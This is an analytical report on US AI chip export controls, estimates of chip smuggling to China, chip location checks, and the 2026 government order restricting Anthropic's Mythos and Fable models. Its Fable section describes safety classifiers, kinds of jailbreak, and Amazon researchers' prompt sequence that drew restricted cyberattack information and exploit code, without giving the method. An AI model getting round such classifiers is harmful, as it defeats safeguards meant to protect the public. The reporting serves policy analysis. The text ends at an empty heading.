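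The rules are better suited to China than to terrorists. Chinese developers want tens of thousands of connected chips, which are hard to rent without anyone noticing, and most of them are established companies with known headquarters. The exceptions also make sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China and earn money. On the day BIS issued the November rule, President Trump said of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. But the H200 is already more than good enough for a terrorist.

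The rules might still affect terrorists indirectly. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major releases if it loses its overseas computing. A terrorist group waiting to download a more capable model would then have to wait longer. That delay could well matter more to the group than all the licence requirements together, although it would not affect models already published or those from developers elsewhere.

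To reach such a group directly, BIS would have to set a threshold of about sixteen chips, or roughly 250,000 TPP, and apply it to buyers in friendly countries. That would cover many universities, hospitals and small firms. It would still miss groups in the United States, because domestic sales are not normally exports and the November rule does not cover computing rented from American data centres. Asking buyers what the servers are for, as chemical suppliers do with precursors, would not help much, because almost any business can give a believable reason for wanting two servers.

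## Smuggling and the tracking of chips

An export licence covers a chip until it reaches its first buyer. For premise 4, that governments can track chips, to hold, governments must also know where the chip goes afterwards. Most of the evidence on this concerns China, where buyers have paid smugglers for thousands of banned chips. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress "yes, there is chip smuggling", according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*.

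### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, working cloud companies buy large batches from manufacturers and pass some of them on. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. A computer then picked random values from those ranges, added up the chips and repeated the process many times. The central estimate is the median of the resulting totals.

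CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave legal trade and reach a user in China, so the amount diverted should roughly match the amount resold. The paper estimates diversion from indictments and press investigations, and resale from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells. The median estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents diverted and 700,000 resold, in a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. The combined estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

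| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates share some of their sources. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS. All three also depend on the same few newspaper investigations. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a lot of chips, and the range leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips and compares it to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

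### What seizures and court cases reveal

The first American convictions for diverting AI chips came in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). They had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of the chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*). Authorities investigating separate schemes seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey and charged two other men. In November 2025, federal authorities also arrested four men accused of sending chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025).

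The largest case involves people linked to the California server maker Super Micro, which is not itself a defendant. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and that a third defendant is a fugitive.

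The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 people charged in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. Singapore has also arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, and Taiwan has indicted nine over Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

Court cases are good evidence of how smuggling works, and a single arrest can expose years of earlier sales, but they are a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled in total. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly nine-tenths of them from two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed. The known total would be far smaller if investigators had missed either case, so it could also be far too low if they have missed another of that size.

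The sums in indictments can also overstate how much was smuggled. They may include chips that a defendant ordered but never shipped, and most of the allegations have yet to be proved. The same server can also be counted twice if it appears in both an indictment and a reporter's account of the Chinese market.

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, an analyst has to guess what share is detected. Epoch AI estimates between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Across that range, the true total could be anywhere from 1.25 to ten times the known amount. Public records help little, as C4ADS, an American nonprofit, found only 56 chips in the Chinese purchases it tracked between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are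 sold*.

The number of smuggling cases found also depends on how many people are looking. A member of Congress told Peters that BIS had only 11 officers checking buyers abroad. Even an inspector's visit may not uncover smuggling. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy a Commerce Department inspector, after the real ones had gone to China.

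### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. A nuclear inspector would call the other 50,000 unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

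Until November 2026, a Singapore company could buy these chips for its data centres without a licence, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Sending them on to China was illegal. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

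The case became a scandal in late October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive until 2025, had passed information to Beijing, and that she was connected to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). China calls the spying claim groundless, and the US attorney general said in November that investigators had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of affairs with Alice Huang and with an Nvidia executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after lobbying by President Trump, according to *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (NPR, via WXXI News, 2026).

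On the day of his return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, so the delay may have done little harm in this case, but another supplier could lawfully have sold to it in the meantime.

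In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said* compares that remark with his testimony to House committees on 1 December 2026, when he acknowledged reports of smuggling and did not deny it. According to the Republican majority's summary in House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. A chief executive may well not remember such a figure, but no government register held it either, and investigators had to ask Nvidia for it.

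### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. The method needs a secret key inside each chip, a matching public key that the manufacturer keeps on file, and trusted servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

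Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds sets this limit:

200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, since cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. (A radio link through the air is faster than fibre, so the strict limit is 1,500 kilometres.)

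Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal in fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it therefore cannot be in Hong Kong or mainland China. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule it out, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds, so the server would need to be close to the data centre and well connected to it.

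This check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, since a machine that doesn't work can't sign anything. But a valid reply shows only that the key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. Someone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere, so the chip has to resist tampering. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass. If a chip stops answering, officials would need to send someone to look, because it may have been smuggled, broken, switched off or put on a network with no outside connection.

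CNAS recommends that BIS make regular proof of a chip's location a condition of its export licence. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would allow location signals, inspections or statements by companies.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to indicate which country a chip is in, which it offers to customers as an option. A customer who plans to smuggle chips can presumably decline it. Nvidia opposes making such tracking a legal requirement, and its trade association has called the bill's mechanisms potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says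 Nvidia staff told him in private that "of course we can do this". They did not put it in writing. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

### Licences inside the chip

A location check can detect smuggling but does not stop the smuggled chip from working. Chips could also be designed to need a digital licence to run. The issuer, either the manufacturer or a government, would sign a short file that permits one particular chip to work for a set period, such as a month, or for a set number of operations. A small security processor in the chip would check the signature and track how much of the licence remains. If no new licence arrived before the old one ran out, the chip would slow down or stop.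 If the issuer renewed monthly licences only after a successful location check, a chip smuggled into China would work for a month at most, unless someone defeated the mechanism.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Unlike a licence, which controls only whether a chip may run, the processor could also enforce conditions on the chip's work, such as requiring a safety test before a large training run continues. Its owners could update the rules as agreements changed.

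Aarne and Petrie wrote their study for ARIA, a British government research agency, when flexHEGs were still a proposal. Some parts already existed, including open-source designs for security chips. The enclosure was harder, because engineers know less about proving that physical protection is sound than about proving that software is correct. No manufacturer is publicly known to have built the complete system into an AI chip by December 2026, but location software is much closer to general use.

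The factory also has to be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has tampered with n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 tampered devices but only 1.6% for sixteen, which is enough to run one of the largest open-weight models. Other checks would raise these odds, but whoever needs the fewest chips would still be the least likely to be caught. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they aim the system at the most powerful models. They also note that stealing a model from a protected data centre might require compromising only one device.

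### Objections to built-in controls

Customers, particularly armed forces and banks, may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their equipment is. A location check can reveal fairly little. CNAS proposes that the owner prove only that a chip is not in China, which doesn't require an address or any information about the chip's work. A flexHEG that verifies training runs would need access to much more information, although it could confirm that a run followed the rules without passing on the details.

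The fear of a remote off switch is harder to answer because renewable licences are one, although location checks don't require one. A government could refuse renewals during a trade dispute, and a criminal who stole the signing key might be able to blackmail the owners of thousands of data centres. An ordinary failure at the issuer could stop hospitals' computers along with everyone else's. Long licences and grace periods reduce these dangers, but they also let smugglers use each chip for longer. Anthropic's withdrawal of its best models in June 2026 gave foreign customers a reason to worry.

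Foreign trust in American chips is already low. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors. An American law requiring location checks would make that reassurance harder to believe, even if the mechanism could only check location. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest publishing the designs, developing them jointly, or fitting each device with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and having it work only when both processors agree. Any of these would take years of cooperation, while the United States could require location checks starting with the next generation of chips.

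A software update could add location checks to some of the chips already sold, because the H100 and later chips contain a key for signing messages. But people holding smuggled chips have no reason to install it. Supporters can reply that old chips wear out and lose value as faster ones arrive, so the uncontrolled stock will matter less each year for training frontier models. But those chips will still be able to run a downloaded model for much longer.

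### Chips for rogue actors

There appears to be no public record of a terrorist group seeking large numbers of AI chips, or of a small pariah state doing so on anything like China's scale. The American prosecutions described above all concern China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also names Russia as a destination, but Russia is a great power, not a rogue actor.

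The lack of cases is only weak evidence that rogue actors don't want chips. Epoch AI deliberately counted only smuggling to China, and American investigators have concentrated on it too. The few chips a small group needs would also be very hard to detect. Epoch AI's list includes a student who moved six A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and a merchant who moved 60. If 1% of the 3.56 million H100s and H200s that IFP counted stopped responding to location checks in a year because they had failed or their owners had retired them, officials would have about 35,600 unresponsive chips to explain, and 16 stolen ones would not stand out among them.

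Price is not much of a barrier either. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that rate, sixteen chips would cost $800,000, which a wealthy cult could afford. In most rich countries, the cult could buy them legally for less.

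## Export controls and access limits on models

A group that has bought two servers still needs a model to run on them, and it would not need the servers if it had an account on a hosted model. The United States has tried two controls on models themselves. It required a licence to export weights, but BIS never enforced the requirement. It also issued an order restricting who could use two of Anthropic's models, which was in force for 18 days. Developers' own limits on their customers have lasted longer.

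### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 on the control list. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. That much training takes just under five months on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed. A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad. The entry didn't cover the use of a hosted model, so a developer could still serve foreign customers from its own servers.

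The control would have mostly restricted companies from countries outside a group of close allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, an exception let American companies and those from certain allied countries export closed weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries. BIS also meant to require strict security for the most advanced weights stored abroad. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model large enough to fall under the entry.

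BIS exempted open-weight models, however much compute their developers had used. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, presumably because foreign buyers could already download a more powerful one without a licence.

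Because closed models weaker than the best open ones would have been exempt, the control on a closed model would have ended once open models caught up. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026, that would typically have happened within seven months of a closed model's release. The licence could have protected the leaders' head start, but only by briefly delaying the spread of a capability.

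The licence requirement would have done little against terrorists. No developer would have sought a licence to send weights to a terrorist group, and the group could have downloaded an exempt model. The security conditions might have made it harder to steal weights from foreign data centres.

BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and wrote in November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight reports that the November rule removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights, and a provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad. Because the control was never enforced, nobody knows how well a licence requirement for weights would work.

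### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without being ordered to. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which take longer to repair than to find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that figure and announced about 150 more partners.

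A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block responses to dangerous requests.

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". An unusual prompt that gets past the classifiers often reaches only the harmless requests in this margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal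 jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks, although some customers disliked this.

This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, and it would have stopped a terrorist group from buying Mythos. But the defenders' head start depends on other developers, such as Moonshot, which published Kimi K3 in July.

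### OpenAI's release to approved partners

OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June because the government asked it to. DW reports that officials wanted only vetted partners to have it at first. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the government had approved the partners on OpenAI's short list. In its announcement, quoted in a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks.

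The request to OpenAI was officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for the government to examine new models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But by 26 June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, calls the voluntary system coercive in practice.

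### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The department did not publish the letter, but reporters saw copies. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

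The phrase "foreign person" covered a customer in Canada, an engineer in California on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

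Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The other provision lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

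BIS's "is informed" letters usually restrict dealings with particular buyers who may be involved in making weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, and its stated concern was rival armed forces. So the closest the United States has come to treating a model like a weapons material was, in law, a measure against great powers. The letter also covered foreign terrorists, but an American terrorist would have remained free to use Fable because the licence rule was based on nationality.

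Six days later, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things.

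### What prompted it

Both sides agree that the order followed a report by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with officials on Thursday 11 June. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

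The parties disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. Unnamed officials told Politico they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Politico's account, in which Amodei argued by phone that the bypass was narrow, fits most of both versions.

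Anthropic's description of the flaw changed slightly. On 12 June it said the method had found a few minor software weaknesses, all already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write an equivalent demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

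Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the group had done so or how officials knew. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their talks. Lutnick's letter referred to military intelligence in China and Russia, but any order under that provision would have to, so the reference is weak evidence for the claim.

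The Amazon report is much better supported as the trigger. Sacks and Anthropic both describe it, and the remedy was a new classifier aimed at Amazon's method. Suspicion about China may have added urgency.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide whether a model needs controlling. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask what the model adds to the tools an adversary already has. A capability-based approach treats a sensitive capability as enough reason for control, even if other models have it. By the incremental test, the order achieved almost nothing against Amazon's bypass method, because anyone could download Kimi K2.7 and do the same work. Officials may have feared that someone would extend the bypass until it exposed everything Mythos could do, which no downloadable model could match. Anthropic says the reported method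 exposed none of those abilities.

### Partial relief and the lifting of the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended this to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the order, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the approved organisations more than it trusted the classifiers.

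Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By Spencer Fane's account, his letter records three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic said its new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, share what it learns about misuse, and supply computing power for joint research.

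It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might let a government say in advance which score would justify an order.

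In June there was no such standard, and the letter of 30 June did not create one. The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence if circumstances change or if it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments, whose exact terms are secret. Spencer Fane points out that the letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Whether the licence returns therefore depends a good deal on how officials feel about the company. In September, Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and that the administration trusted it, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

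### Who could use Mythos afterwards

Anthropic kept restricting access to Mythos after the export controls ended, as it had before they were imposed. The end of the licence requirement did not oblige it to sell the model to anyone. Two accounts of Mythos after June are therefore both right, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic wrote that the export controls were gone and access was "restored", while Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, written in July, describes Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions.

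| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over fifteen countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Also users of Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws |
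| September | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists; Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security |

It is less clear why foreign partners had to wait. All the organisations approved on 26 June were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic said on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government to bring back international partners, so officials evidently still had a say after the legal requirement had ended. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), although that is a personal website. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November version as open to vetted organisations and gives no nationality limit.

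Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the August change. Claude Security uses the model for one job, so customers have less freedom than with direct access. Anthropic has also loosened Fable's classifiers. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust.

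### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, Anthropic sends only the answer across the border. The weights stay on its servers, where the customer can't inspect them.

Some of a model's answers could be exports under the existing rules, since a text such as the unpublished design of a uranium centrifuge might be controlled technology. But Lutnick's order applied equally to a request for a cooking recipe. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws about transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

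Mayer Brown's note on Mondaq identifies two weaknesses in that extension. Controlled technology has to be information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not name the item. BIS had also advised earlier, on cloud computing, that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. However, the 2018 act gives the department wide discretion over emerging technologies, and a judge might hesitate to overrule it on national security.

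The November 2026 rule on rented chips doesn't settle whether export controls cover remote use of a model, because BIS based the rule on transfers of physical chips. Answering a prompt from a server in the United States sends no hardware abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill on rented chips, would give BIS clearer authority over remote access to controlled items, but someone would still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item.

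Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Lifting the order probably removed most of the reason for the suit. If the government's reading of the law is right, any AI company could have to determine every user's nationality at short notice. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on the control list with technical criteria, so developers would know which models it covers.

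### Published information

Export controls generally don't cover published material. Under Part 734 of the regulations, technology and software count as "published" once people can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website or putting a book in a library is enough. Moonshot's weights therefore need no American export licence, and an American developer doesn't need one to post its own.

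The June order and the proposed ban on virologist-level weights therefore raise different legal problems. The order concerned a closed, unpublished model. A ban would have to stop publication itself, so BIS or Congress would first have to narrow the exclusion, as they have done before for encryption.

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. In 1996 President Clinton moved most of it to the Commerce Department's export control list, but the department still controlled encryption source code, even when someone had posted it online. The same code could be exported freely if it was printed in a book, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. Nobody could do that with a large model such as Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights would fill 560 million pages at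 one character per weight and 5,000 characters per page.

### The encryption cases

Hoefer writes that the debates after the encryption lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. The lawsuits themselves settled rather less. Three people sued, with different results:

- Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk of source code from a textbook. Officials had let the book itself go abroad. A district judge in Washington ruled for the government in 1996.
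- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and they never ruled on it.
- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new rules.

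The judges in Bernstein's and Junger's cases protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. That reasoning fits model weights badly, because no person writes the weights and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. The Bernstein panel also said it was not treating all software as expression. A developer could answer that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and that scientists publish them alongside papers as part of the same communication. American courts have not yet settled whether weights are protected speech.

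Even if weights count as speech, a court could still uphold a ban. The Junger court said the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Preventing a pandemic is such an interest. A ban limited to models with a virologist's skills would restrict much less speech than a ban on every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The government would still have to show that the danger is real, and the one large laboratory trial found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit. Opponents could also propose a milder measure, such as requiring developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

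The form of the ban would also matter, because courts are most suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. The Bernstein panel objected to the encryption rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate deadlines and court review. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic had the same faults. A licensing scheme for weights would be easier to defend in court if it had a published test of model ability, a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

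One precedent, on weapons secrets, favours the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed much the same information. The magazine then published its article. An American ban on publishing weights could become pointless in the same way if a developer in another country released a comparable model.

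## Economic and political objections

Chip controls cost American companies money, and Nvidia, which has the most to lose, is their most persistent critic. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepts some limits for national security but wants to sell to China within them. He told Congress in December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also argues that Chinese developers who work with Nvidia's chips and software will come to depend on them. In 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

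The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, said in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would give the world market to competitors. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), David Sacks led the camp within the Trump administration that favoured selling chips to China. Sacks argued that selling weaker Nvidia chips there was better than leaving the whole market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

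Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling the H20 chip to China in July 2025 by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark so offended Chinese officials that they told companies not to buy the chip. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against such sales in January 2026. He wrote that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", because China would build its own industry whatever the United States did. He expected this to take many years and thought American chips would only help China in the meantime.

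### The quarrel over nuclear weapons

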